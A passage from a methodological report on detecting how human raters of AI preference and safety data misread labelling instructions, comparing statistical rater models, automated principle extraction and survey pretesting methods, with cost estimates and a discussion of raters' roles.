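| Weight on length | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The weights come from the log-odds in each row. For Rater 2, these are ln(44/6) = 1.99, ln(42/8) = 1.66, ln(13/37) = −1.05 and ln(10/40) = −1.39. Their average, 0.30, is the weight on correctness. In the last two rows the correct response is the colder one, so the weight on warmth is the average with those two signs reversed, which is 1.52. Regression software would give almost the same numbers.

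The weights show that Rater 2 follows a rule about as closely as Rater 1 does, but Rater 2's rule is about warmth. They also show that Rater 3 is probably guessing. Agreement rates alone don't reveal this difference, because both raters' rates look like the result of guessing.

A large weight on warmth can mean that Rater 2 reads "helpful" as "supportive". It can also mean that Rater 2 can't spot the mistakes, sees two responses that look equally correct, and may be using warmth to break the tie. The regression gives the same weights in both cases, so designers can tell them apart only if the mistakes are obvious, as in the separating pairs they build for a pilot.

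With many raters, designers can estimate both the average weight on a feature and how much that weight varies between raters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) gives each rater their own weight on feature j, drawn from a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. If some raters read the instructions differently than designers intended, τ_j will be large for the feature they reward. If nearly all raters share the unintended reading, τ_j will be small and only β_j will look wrong, so designers have to check the averages against what they intended as well as look for disagreement.

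Movva and colleagues tried inferring each rater's rule from the labels in Community Alignment, a preference dataset that records who gave each label. Raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, but the spread across raters was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Under the model, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. This is probably a difference in taste, but a minority who took "helpful" to mean "supportive" would produce the same kind of pattern in the labels.

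### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this approach. Each of their Annotator Policy Models predicts one rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels from a list of concepts that appear in the text. With these models, they found raters who were judging whole conversations instead of the model's reply.

The researchers built the list of concepts by having GPT-4o pick out every safety-relevant word or phrase in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Software that measures similarity of meaning then marked about ten of them as present in each text. The concepts cover only what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, because judging harm would already depend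 on someone's interpretation of the policy.

The researchers then fitted one of two simple models to each rater's labels:

- Non-negative logistic regression gives each concept a weight of zero or more. For GPT-4o as a rater on BeaverTails, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "substances" 1.19.
- OR-of-AND rules mark a text unsafe if any one rule applies. GPT-4o's rules included "weaponry" on its own and "substances AND drug consumption methods".

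Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. That suits safety labels, but a version for preference pairs would also need negative weights, since a rater can prefer shorter or less formal answers.

The raters were five language models, and the paper's reported accuracy of over 80% applies to only some of its tests. On the BeaverTails subset about drugs and weapons, the logistic version correctly predicted 73% to 82% of labels it hadn't seen. When the researchers applied the same concepts to another dataset, WildGuardMix, the range was 74% to 79%. The rules were about as accurate overall but missed many of the texts that raters had marked unsafe. They caught only 47% of the BeaverTails texts that one rater, Qwen3-4b, had marked unsafe, so they describe only part of that rater's policy.

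To check that the models could recover a known difference, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, drug concepts distinguished the model fitted to the first run, and weapon concepts distinguished the model fitted to the second. This was an easy test, because the planted rules were absolute and the concept list covered both topics thoroughly.

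A second check tested whether the concepts affected the rater's decision. GPT-4o made minimal edits to texts that a rater had marked unsafe, removing the concepts responsible, and the rater labelled them again. The new label matched the fitted model's prediction for most edited texts. However, some edits would have changed almost anyone's label, such as one that turned advice on shipping a bomb into advice on shipping a gift. For preference data, a more demanding test would be to remove only the reassurance from the bread answer and keep its ten tips.

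The human labels came from DICES, in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations with an AI model. The researchers built a new list of concepts that separated the user's actions from the model's, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted OR-of-AND rules to each person's labels and to the experts' gold labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the person's set. This comparison identified the raters who marked a conversation unsafe because of the user's message. Like a pilot study, it can also reveal an interpretation of the instructions that most raters share.

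The researchers also compared demographic groups. The rules for Millennials, but not for older raters, marked a conversation unsafe if it contained a false claim and the model was kind and changed the subject. In the paper's example, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the model talked warmly about nature and asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. Younger raters may have understood the policy differently or had a different view of what was harmful. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

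Different rules can also describe the same behaviour. Some rules unique to White raters mostly covered conversations that other groups had also marked unsafe, but those groups' models described them with different rules. A rule that appears in only one rater's model is therefore a reason to look at the conversations it covers, since other raters may have labelled them the same way. The accuracy tests used language models' labels and the datasets' original labels, so they don't show how accurately one person's rules can be inferred from 350 labels.

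### Strict raters and items that groups answer differently

Two raters can judge the same quality and still disagree because one is stricter. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. The correlations between their scores for each team were between 0.35 and 0.55, so they partly agreed on which work was better, even though Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, which might suggest that they had understood the task differently.

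Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, separate strictness from quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for summaries scored from 1 to 5:

log[P(score c + 1)/P(score c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c.

Here θ_i is the quality of summary i, ρ_r is the severity of rater r, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on criterion d, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. Increasing a rater's severity by 1 divides the odds that they give the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this kind of model to OpenAI's summarisation data.

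A rater's severity doesn't affect comparisons between two responses because it lowers both by the same amount. The difference (θ_A − ρ_r) − (θ_B − ρ_r) equals θ_A − θ_B, the gap in the Bradley–Terry model. Rasch models are therefore mainly useful when raters score responses one at a time.

Even then, a rater's severity estimate may not reveal that they read the instructions differently. Suppose a rater scores warm responses one point too high and curt ones one point too low. If the two kinds are equally common, the errors cancel and the rater's severity looks average. The misreading shows up only in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, which will be positive for warm responses and negative for curt ones. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition expects data to fit the model, instead of adjusting the model to fit the data, so an analyst in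 that tradition would investigate such a pattern. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that it may be unrealistic to assume a rater is equally severe on everything they rate.

Severity estimates are also only relative. As *DRIVE-T* (2025) notes, the model needs constraints before its parameters have definite values, and analysts often set average severity to zero. If every rater is stricter than the designers intended, the estimates won't show it.

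Test developers have a related method for finding faulty questions, called *differential item functioning*. They match people from two groups on overall ability and check whether the groups still answer a particular question differently. For preference data, the overall level could be a rater's agreement with the gold labels on the other pairs, S. The usual regression is

log-odds of choosing the gold response = a + b·S + c·G + d·S·G,

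where G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If c isn't zero, matched raters from the two groups differ on this pair, and if d isn't zero, the size of the gap depends on S.

Suppose a vendor has two offices with 100 raters each, who match the gold labels on about 82% of the other pairs. On the bread pair, 80 raters in the first office choose A, but only 40 in the second do. The odds of choosing A are 4 to 1 in the first office and 2 to 3 in the second, a sixfold difference, so c is −ln 6, or about −1.8. The second office may have briefed its raters to be encouraging. Its raters might also know less about baking, so designers would still need to ask them.

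The method requires designers to know which groups to compare. It also fails if the pairs used for matching have the same problem, because the second office's raters would then look less able overall, and the matching would hide part of the gap. Testing 200 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about ten false alarms.

A difference between groups' overall rates doesn't indicate differential item functioning. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of AI conversations and reported detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for White raters, a gap that a difference in severity could explain. The study also found differences that depended on the content, which are closer to differential item functioning.

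Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on features of responses instead of individual pairs. They checked whether predictions improved when each demographic group had its own weight for a feature. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied with age, education and gender, and the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics. Their test differs from the standard method because they didn't first match raters on an overall level.

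### How a shared reading disappears into the "true" label

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* explains more fully why labels vary. It divides the influences on rater i's label for item j on occasion t into five parts, illustrated here with the bread pair.

| Part | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The interpretation of the item that raters share | Most raters consider A more helpful |
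| β_j | The item's difficulty | The bad tip about flour is easy to miss |
| ρ_i | The rater's general tendency | One rater is careless on every pair |
| σ_ijt | The occasion | A rater is tired that afternoon |
| δ_ij | The rater's own interpretation of this item | One rater wants warmth here |

When raters interpret an instruction differently, the effect belongs in δ_ij, the rater-by-item term. Separating this effect from tiredness requires repeated labels of the same items by the same raters, which few datasets include.

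The paper tests the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. They later judged whether their own and each other's answers made sense. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items accounted for most of the variance in errors that the model could assign (0.55, compared with 0.09 for raters and 0.05 for trials). When they counted an answer as an error only if the rater later rejected it, the variance between raters was 1.41 and the variance between items was almost zero.

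The effect of ambiguity also reversed depending on which answer counted as correct. On ambiguous items, people had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus that they had on other items, but only 0.68 times the odds of later rejecting their own answer. The first result partly follows from the definition of ambiguity, since the researchers called an item ambiguous if people accepted more than one answer to it. The second suggests that people who gave unpopular answers often had an interpretation they still stood by.

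This is modest evidence for the full framework. There were only four raters, and the two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same answer, not separate occasions. The researchers measured the interaction between the person who gave an answer and the person who judged it, so they never directly estimated how a particular rater interpreted a particular item.

The framework also can't detect a shared misreading from raters' labels alone. Suppose the intended reading favours A in the bread pair by 1.5, but every rater takes "helpful" to mean "supportive", which shifts the gap by −3. The labels depend only on the sum, −1.5, so a model with μ_j = −1.5 and no shift fits them exactly as well as one with μ_j = 1.5 and a shift of −3. Software will normally return the first, because it treats what raters share as the truth and individual interpretations as departures from it.

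The analyst can estimate the gap the designers intend by having them label pairs too. If the designers' choices on a set of similar pairs imply a gap of 1.5 and the raters' choices imply −1.5, the shift is −3. But the analyst has to analyze the two groups separately. If two designers are added to a pool of 50 raters, the average gap moves only from −1.5 to about −1.4, and the designers look like two unusual raters.

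The regression on correctness, warmth and length avoids this problem differently, by never estimating a true label from the raters' consensus. If everyone rewards warmth, every rater's weight on warmth will be large. The designers need to code the features and know what weights they wanted.

### Describing preference data in words

Regression on a prepared list of features can find only what designers thought to include. Two newer methods let software propose the features. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the procedure of Constitutional AI, in which a language model applies written principles to produce labels. Their method starts with the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

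1. A language model reads each pair and its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, deciding which response it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. Software discards principles that are relevant to under 10% of pairs or don't help, then ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

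The resulting list is short enough for designers to compare with their instructions. To test whether the method could recover preferences that a language model doesn't share, the researchers reversed the human labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. Without any principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 others. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The method can therefore pick up an unexpected rule, although reversing every label is an extreme case.

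Findeis and colleagues also tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 preferences from three datasets. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" correctly predicted 57% to 58% of the relevant choices in two of the datasets. The raters probably didn't follow this rule consciously. The researchers warn that their principles only correlate with choices, and that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

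A principle can also be as vague as the instruction it should explain. If the software reports that raters "select the more helpful response", designers don't learn what raters mean by "helpful", and the language model testing the principle applies its own interpretation. Designers should ask for principles that avoid the instruction's wording, as they would in a written question to raters.

Movva and colleagues' method converts the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model then compares pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes them. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects choices when length is held constant.

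On LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, this analysis found that refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Users often chose an unsafe answer over a justified refusal. Although these users had not misread any instruction to value safety, training on their votes as a measure of helpfulness would have the same unwanted effect on a model as if they had. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

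The features also partly matched the reasons people gave. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons with a written explanation, at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also tested their own method against the older Inverse Constitutional AI. They found that 43 of their top 50 features had a statistically significant effect on choices, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. They also found that their method tended to produce specific features and the older one broader principles, so designers could reasonably use both.

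Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because the numerical representation is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. This is a serious limitation for the bread example, where their method might reveal that raters reward reassurance but probably not that they reward it at the expense of accuracy. The method also explained Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data poorly. Its improvement over chance was only 30% of a trained reward model's, compared with 93% on LMArena.

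### Too few labels, correlated features and missing concepts

The worked example used 200 balanced pairs per rater, which gave Rater 2's weights a standard error of about 0.19. With only 20 balanced pairs, the standard error would be about 0.6, and the 95% confidence interval for a warmth weight of 1.5 would run from 0.3 to 2.7. Ordinary pairs are less informative because many don't differ in warmth. Even in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found too few labels per rater to estimate many individual weights at once. When they adjusted a single weight for each rater, using up to 16 of that rater's conversations, predictions improved by only about 1%.

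Searching for a rule in so few labels is riskier than estimating a weight chosen in advance. Findeis and colleagues produced a separate list of principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 labels, and had no labels left over to test them on. A principle unrelated to a user's choices has a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine labels, so among 100 such principles, about two would appear to explain that user well. Estimates for the whole pool are much more precise, so these methods are better at finding a widely shared reading than at classifying one rater.

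Labels are less informative when features occur together. If warmth and length have a correlation of 0.9, designers need roughly five times as many labels to estimate either weight as precisely as they would if the two were uncorrelated. Adding short, kind answers and long, dry ones reduces the correlation, but someone has to write them. If the kinder response is always the longer one, no number of labels can distinguish a preference for warmth from a preference for length. Movva and colleagues therefore recommend checking which features vary between responses before collecting labels.

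A precise weight can still be misread if a factor outside the model explains it. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts, so raters were probably rejecting answers that did not stick to the question. Hostility to the subject was a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

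Missing concepts can also make a careful rater look careless. Oesterling and colleagues needed a concept list for DICES that distinguished the user's behaviour from the model's to identify people who judged the whole conversation. A list with just "weaponry" and "substances" can't show whose words a rater objected to. In the worked example, Rater 3 may be guessing, or may consistently choose the response that sounds more like an expert, which none of the three features measures. Showing Rater 3 some of the pairs again would help distinguish these two possibilities.

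## How the methods compare, and what each would catch in preference data

Survey researchers have tested the same questions with different methods several times, and the methods often flagged different problems. These comparisons include two methods this report hasn't covered yet, expert review and behaviour coding. The comparisons all concern survey questions, so their lessons for preference data are inferences.

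### Expert review and behaviour coding

In an expert review, people who know how to write questionnaires read a draft and note where respondents could go wrong. They work alone or as a panel, and some use a checklist such as the Questionnaire Appraisal System (QAS), which has 26 checks for each question, including whether it contains a vague term. A lab could have reviewers read its rating guidelines the same way before hiring any raters.

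Charles Cannell and his colleagues at the University of Michigan developed behaviour coding in the 1960s. Analysts go through recorded interviews and count signs of trouble, such as a respondent asking what a question means or an interviewer changing its wording. They typically mark a question for repair if these signs occur in 15–20% of interviews. Raters work without an interviewer, so a lab would have to count other signs, such as questions in a chat room, reopened guidelines, changed answers and long pauses.

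*Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) describes a comparison of both approaches on a survey of elderly people. Two methods based on behaviour gave very similar results, and so did three of the four that needed no new data, including a review by five experts. But the two sets of methods identified very different problems. Behaviour codes record problems that visibly occurred, whereas reviewers point out potential ones.

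Neither behaviour coding nor expert review is well suited to catching raters who misread an instruction with confidence. Presser and colleagues note that people can misunderstand a closed question without giving any sign of it, so behaviour coding will probably miss the problem. Reviewers can notice that "helpful" is vague, but they have to guess how raters will interpret it. *The devil is in the detail*, an article on surveys in global health, says that experts can't predict how respondents will interpret a question.

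### How far the methods agree

Stanley Presser and Johny Blair published the best-known comparison in 1994. They tested conventional pretests, behaviour coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels, and repeated each method to see whether it gave the same results. In a conventional pretest, interviewers run the survey on a few people and then report what went badly. The expert panels found the most problems and were the most cost-effective. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding were best at finding problems that affected interviewers. Across the study, the most common problems concerned what questions meant to respondents.

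Later papers differ on how well cognitive interviews did in that study. *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods* (Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, 2005) reports that the interviews found the fewest problems. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) reports that the interviews found more than conventional pretests and perhaps more than behaviour coding. Different people carried out each method, so the panels may have done well because of who sat on them.

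Rothgeb and colleagues designed their study to remove that doubt. Three research organisations tested the same 83 questions, drawn from three questionnaires, using expert review, the QAS checklist and cognitive interviews. They rotated so that each organisation used every method, each time on a different questionnaire. On average, they flagged 52% of the questions with expert review, 49% with cognitive interviews and 98% with the checklist, which is too many to help designers decide what to fix.

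Reviewers and interviewers flagged about the same number of questions but often different ones, and their results had a correlation of only 0.27. In the 15 worst questions, problems with content, mainly vague topics and undefined terms, made up 51% of what the interviews found but 29% of what the reviewers found.

Yan and colleagues compared five methods on 15 questions, split into five groups of three. The questions within each group were meant to measure the same thing. Four experts rated each question, and interviewers tested each in about 15 cognitive interviews. The questions that experts rated worse tended to cause *fewer* problems in interviews (correlation −0.41, which could be due to chance with so few questions).

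The results by type of problem matter more for misread instructions. Experts and interviewers agreed closely on which questions were hard to answer from memory (0.86), but their views on which were hard to understand were unrelated (−0.09). A lab that relies on reviewers alone could therefore rewrite words that raters understand and leave the ones they misread.

### How repeatable each method is

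Some of this disagreement arises because the same method can give different results when it is repeated or used by different people. In a 1999 study that Yan and colleagues summarise, two rounds of behaviour coding correlated at 0.79, and cognitive interviews by two organisations correlated at 0.68. Later figures are lower. In Rothgeb and colleagues' study, the results from three organisations correlated at 0.34 to 0.38 across all methods combined. In Yan and colleagues' study, correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 between individual interviewers, and the median between experts was 0.36.

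Expert reviewers can find very different problems in the same survey. In *Examining expert reviews as a pretest method*, DeMaio and Landreth (2004) gave a 48-question survey on recycling to three experts, each with at least ten years' experience. They reported 158, 27 and 65 problems. Only 21% of the specific problems were reported by more than one expert. When each expert listed the five worst questions, only one question appeared on all three lists. Some of this variation may reflect differences in time spent, which nobody recorded, or some experts noting a recurring problem only once. Even so, if a lab asks one colleague to check its guidelines, the problems it finds could depend heavily on which colleague it asks.

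Behaviour coding has the best record here, but it will miss a confident misreading just as consistently.

### Which flagged questions really gave bad answers

Presser and Blair counted every flag a method raised as a real problem, as did Rothgeb and colleagues. By that standard, false alarms improve a method's score. Later studies checked the flags against other evidence.

Rothgeb's team followed up with a field survey. According to Presser and colleagues, the questions that the three methods had flagged caused more visible trouble for respondents and interviewers. But the flags didn't lead to better wording. The team rewrote 12 of the worst questions and randomly assigned people to the old or new versions, and the new versions produced just as many visible problems.

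Yan and colleagues checked whether answers to each question correlated with answers to a related one, as they should if people understood both. For example, people who say their neighbours are helpful should also tend to rate the neighbourhood as a good place to live. The more problems a question caused in cognitive interviews, the weaker this correlation tended to be (r = −0.56), while the experts' ratings didn't predict it. With only 15 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

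The researchers had also deliberately made two of the questions worse. The interviews were the only method that identified one of them, by a margin of two or three interviewees, and no method identified the other.

Latent class analysis, a statistical method tested in the same study, did badly. It estimates each question's error rate from the pattern of answers to related questions, without any outside standard. The questions it rated as most error-prone tended to be the more valid ones within their group. This is a warning for labs that hope to find misreadings with a model fitted only to raters' labels.

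*A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) used a stricter standard, the accuracy of answers that researchers had checked against records. Problems found by expert review explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, while those found by the QAS explained 10% and those found by cognitive interviews 7%. Combining expert review with interviews raised the figure to 41%, and adding the QAS didn't raise it further.

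Interviews did better in one study and experts in the other. This may be because records can only be used to check factual answers, whereas most of Yan and colleagues' questions asked about opinions or habits. Preference labels are more like opinions, but designers can compare them with gold labels, much as Maitland's studies compared answers with records. It is therefore unclear which result applies to preference data.

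Maitland also tested which methods predicted problems in a survey of 88 questions. Problems of meaning found by experts, the checklist and interviews, when combined, best predicted how often respondents asked for clarification. Researchers repeated 53 of the questions two weeks later to check whether answers changed. The best predictors of unstable answers were mostly problems with recall, sensitivity and answer categories, not with meaning. One possible explanation is that people who misread a question misread it the same way twice.

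### What changes when the task is rating

Because a rater applies the same instruction to thousands of pairs, one misread word can affect an entire dataset. The repetition also gives designers enough answers from each rater to work out the rule that rater follows, which a survey researcher with one answer per person can't do. Raters' judgments may also change as they work. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people marked fewer tweets as hate speech or offensive the later the tweets appeared, though the experiment couldn't establish why. Labs should therefore repeat their checks during production.

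Raters are also paid and trained, and their explanations are weaker evidence than a survey respondent's because raters may recite the guidelines. But a lab can record how raters work and call them back.

Preference data is also easier to test directly against an outside standard. Survey researchers rarely know the right answer, because it concerns the respondent's own life and checking it requires special data, so such tests are expensive and rare in surveys. Designers can read the same two responses as the rater and decide which should win, so a lab can run the test with a few days' work.

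Finally, survey researchers can often tolerate small errors, but reinforcement learning can enlarge them. A 52–48 vote looks like a tie in an opinion poll. In the Bradley–Terry model, it gives the winner a reward lead of 0.08. With a penalty strength of 0.03, the formula given earlier for the trained model turns that lead into odds of about 14 to 1. Designers therefore shouldn't dismiss a reading just because few raters mentioned it.

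### What each method would catch

The table below shows how well each method would detect the four ways raters' readings can differ from what designers intend. "Good" means that a competent team would probably find the different reading, "fair" that it might, and "poor" that it would probably miss it. Verdicts marked with a dagger (†) are based on preference data. The others are inferred from surveys, essay scoring and other kinds of labelling.

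| Method | A word taken in another sense | Judging the wrong thing | Different weighting | An easier substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Fair: reviewers notice vague words but must guess the meaning raters choose | Fair: they can see that the text doesn't say what to judge | Fair: they can see that a rule for trade-offs is missing | Poor: the shortcut isn't in the text |
| Behaviour coding | Poor: a confident rater shows no sign of trouble | Fair: reading records show which parts a rater skipped | Poor: a pause shows that a choice was hard, not what settled it | Fair: very fast choices suggest a shortcut, but not which one |
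| Cognitive interviews | Good: most people can say what a word meant to them | Good: they can say what they were judging | Fair: people explain preferences badly, but can react to altered responses | Poor: raters may not notice the shortcut or admit to it |
| Think-aloud sessions | Fair: people seldom define words while choosing | Good: remarks show which text the rater is reacting to | Fair: essay raters voiced conflicts between the guide and their impression | Fair: raters voice only the shortcuts they notice |
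| Written questions | Good: in surveys, they found misread terms about as often as interviews did | Fair: raters can mark the deciding words, but nobody can follow up | Fair: a case test forces a trade-off, but an imaginary one | Poor: raters can write a more respectable reason |
| Separating pairs | Good: choices reveal the meaning, if designers suspected it | Good: a safe reply to a harmful message tests this directly | Good: designers can vary how much of each quality a response has | Good†: OpenAI's raters chose copied opening sentences over human summaries |
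| Fitted rules | Fair: they show what raters reward, which may not be due to the word | Good: they exposed safety raters who judged whole conversations | Good†: they estimate weights directly, as for lists and paragraphs | Good†: they can pick up a preference for length |

How many raters hold a reading affects the methods differently.

| Method | Shared by nearly all raters | Split among raters |
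|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Fair: it doesn't depend on raters, but reviewers may share the designers' assumptions | Fair: reviewers may foresee the reading but not how many hold it |
| Behaviour coding | Poor: nobody hesitates or asks | Fair: some raters may ask about the difference, if they discuss their work |
| Cognitive interviews | Good: a handful is usually enough | Fair: 15 interviews can easily miss a reading held by 10% |
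| Think-aloud sessions | Good: the reading should recur in most sessions | Poor: few teams can afford enough sessions |
| Written questions | Good: designers compare the answers with their own definition | Good: hundreds of answers include small minorities |
| Separating pairs | Good†: raters as a group reject the designers' choice | Good: each rater's pattern of choices shows which reading they hold |
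| Fitted rules | Fair†: the average weights look wrong only if designers compare them with what they wanted | Good†: weights vary between raters, if each gives enough labels |

The verdicts marked with daggers are also less certain than they look. OpenAI's researchers found the shortcut through their comparison with copied sentences, but only when they evaluated the finished model. The fitted rules showed preferences for lists and length, which could simply reflect the raters' tastes. Neither result shows that a lab would have caught a misread instruction before training.

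Methods that ask raters questions and methods that examine their choices complement each other. Questions generally work best for detecting differences in meaning and scope, which raters can usually describe. Raters often can't describe how they weight criteria or what shortcuts they take, so examining their choices generally works best for detecting those differences.

### Cost in people, hours and delay

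These are rough estimates, not figures from the studies. They assume that a comparison takes five minutes and that each hour of interviewing needs another three hours of staff time for preparation and coding.

| Method | Size | Staff hours | Rater hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 3 reviewers | 12 | 0 | 1–2 days |
| Behaviour coding | Records from the labelling screen | 20 | 0 | Until the first labels arrive |
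| Cognitive interviews | 15 one-hour interviews | 60 | 15 | 1–2 weeks |
| Think-aloud sessions | 6 one-hour sessions | 24 | 6 | 1 week |
| Written questions | 200 raters, 5 minutes each | 20 | 17 | 2–3 days |
| Separating pairs | 50 raters, 10 pairs each | 20 | 42 | 1 week |
| Fitted rules | Labels the lab already has | 40 | 0 | Until the first batch arrives |

The delay matters more than the hours if a vendor has already scheduled its raters.

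### An order of use

A lab that hasn't yet collected its labels could combine the methods like this:

1. Two or three people from outside the project review the guidelines, and the designers settle any point on which the reviewers ask what they meant.
2. Interviewers talk to 10 to 15 raters and list every reading they hear.
3. For each reading on the list, the designers build about ten separating pairs and give them to around 50 raters.
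4. The designers label a random sample of ordinary pairs to see how often the readings conflict.
5. When the first production batch arrives, an analyst fits rules to the labels and looks for qualities that raters reward but the instructions don't mention. Interviewers then ask raters about those.

Interviews come early because designers can't build separating pairs for a reading they haven't thought of. The pairs give a much better estimate of how common that reading is. In the running example, raters choose the response that fits their own reading 82% of the time. A rater with the intended reading would match the designers on five or fewer of ten separating pairs only about 2% of the time, so ten pairs sort most raters correctly. If 15 of 50 raters are classified as having the supportive reading, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the whole pool is about 19% to 44%.

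Step 4 shows how much of the data the reading affects. If 30% of raters hold this reading and it conflicts with the intended one on one pair in ten, it changes only about 2% of all labels. But these changes all fall on the pairs that teach the model which quality matters more. On those pairs, as calculated earlier, those raters reduce the right response's learned lead from 1.50 to 0.52.

The fitted rules come last because they need many labels and can find a shortcut that no rater mentioned and no designer suspected. Designers shouldn't wait until then to test the obvious shortcuts, though. Raters seldom report that they choose the longer, more confident or better formatted answer, so it makes sense to build separating pairs for these qualities whatever raters say in interviews.

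A team that already has labels should probably start with the fitted rules, which take no rater time, then use interviews to find out why raters reward what they do. Comparisons in survey research support using several methods, and Yan and colleagues and Maitland both recommend it. They didn't test any particular order, so the one suggested here is based on reasoning about each method's strengths.

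### The case against this order for small teams

By the estimates above, one pass through expert review, interviews, separating pairs and fitted rules takes about 130 staff hours and 57 rater hours. This costs roughly $15,000 at $100 an hour for staff and $30 an hour for raters. That is 5% of the cost of the data for a lab buying 60,000 comparisons at $5 each, and one and a half times the cost of the data for a team buying 2,000 at the same price.

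Small teams would also get less for their money. Twenty or thirty labels per rater are too few to fit a separate rule for each rater. People who have never run a cognitive interview may ask leading questions and then rewrite instructions that were fine. Maitland's results suggest that expert review, the cheapest step, can find most of the problems, at least for factual questions.

A team this small could label the data itself. At five minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take about 170 hours, not much longer than the checks would take. Labelling the data themselves removes the gap between designers and raters, but the designers still have to agree with each other, and OpenAI's researchers agreed on only 73% of summary comparisons. The team would also be training the model on the judgement of only two or three people, which is a poor choice if it wants to know what a wider public prefers.

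If a small team does hire raters, a shorter version takes about 50 staff hours: two outside reviewers, five interviews, and ten separating pairs for ten raters. Five interviews will probably reveal a reading that nearly all raters hold, but could easily miss one that 30% hold. Ten randomly chosen raters have a 97% chance of including someone who holds the less common reading, but the pairs will reveal it only if the team thought to test for it. If the team has to cut further, it should drop the interviews before the pairs, because it can guess likely readings without interviews but needs the pairs to see what raters choose.

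## Misreadings, value disagreements and how to correct the instructions

Suppose a team finds that 15 of its 50 raters read "helpful" as "supportive" and choose the warm answer about dense bread. Correcting them makes sense only if the team hired them to reproduce the designers' judgement, and some projects hire raters for their own judgement instead.

### What the raters are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the *evidence* role, raters tell the designers something they don't know, such as a fact or what a community finds offensive. In the *authority* role, raters' choices count because of who the raters are, as a legislature's do, and give the designers a reason to act even if they disagree.

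The same finding calls for different responses depending on the role:

| Role | What a label records | What to do about the 15 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have chosen | Correct them, and replace those who keep diverging |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether the advice works | Correct them, since warmth has no bearing on it |
| Evidence about a community | What its members value | Keep their labels, because a 30% share is itself a result |
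| Authority | A vote on how the assistant should behave | Perhaps nothing, if they understood what they were voting on |

Few labs could claim that the last row applies to them. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have consented to their having it. Freelancers whom a vendor screened for agreement with the designers aren't such a sample. Even when raters have authority, their view of "harmful" must be a reasonable view of harm and not of something else. The safety raters who marked conversations unsafe because of the user's message were judging the wrong text, so a team should probably correct them whatever their role.

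This choice can affect which raters a lab keeps. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", because they wanted to test training techniques, not define helpfulness. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as the evidence role. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A careful rater who took "helpful" to mean "supportive" could have stayed at Anthropic and failed the screening at OpenAI.

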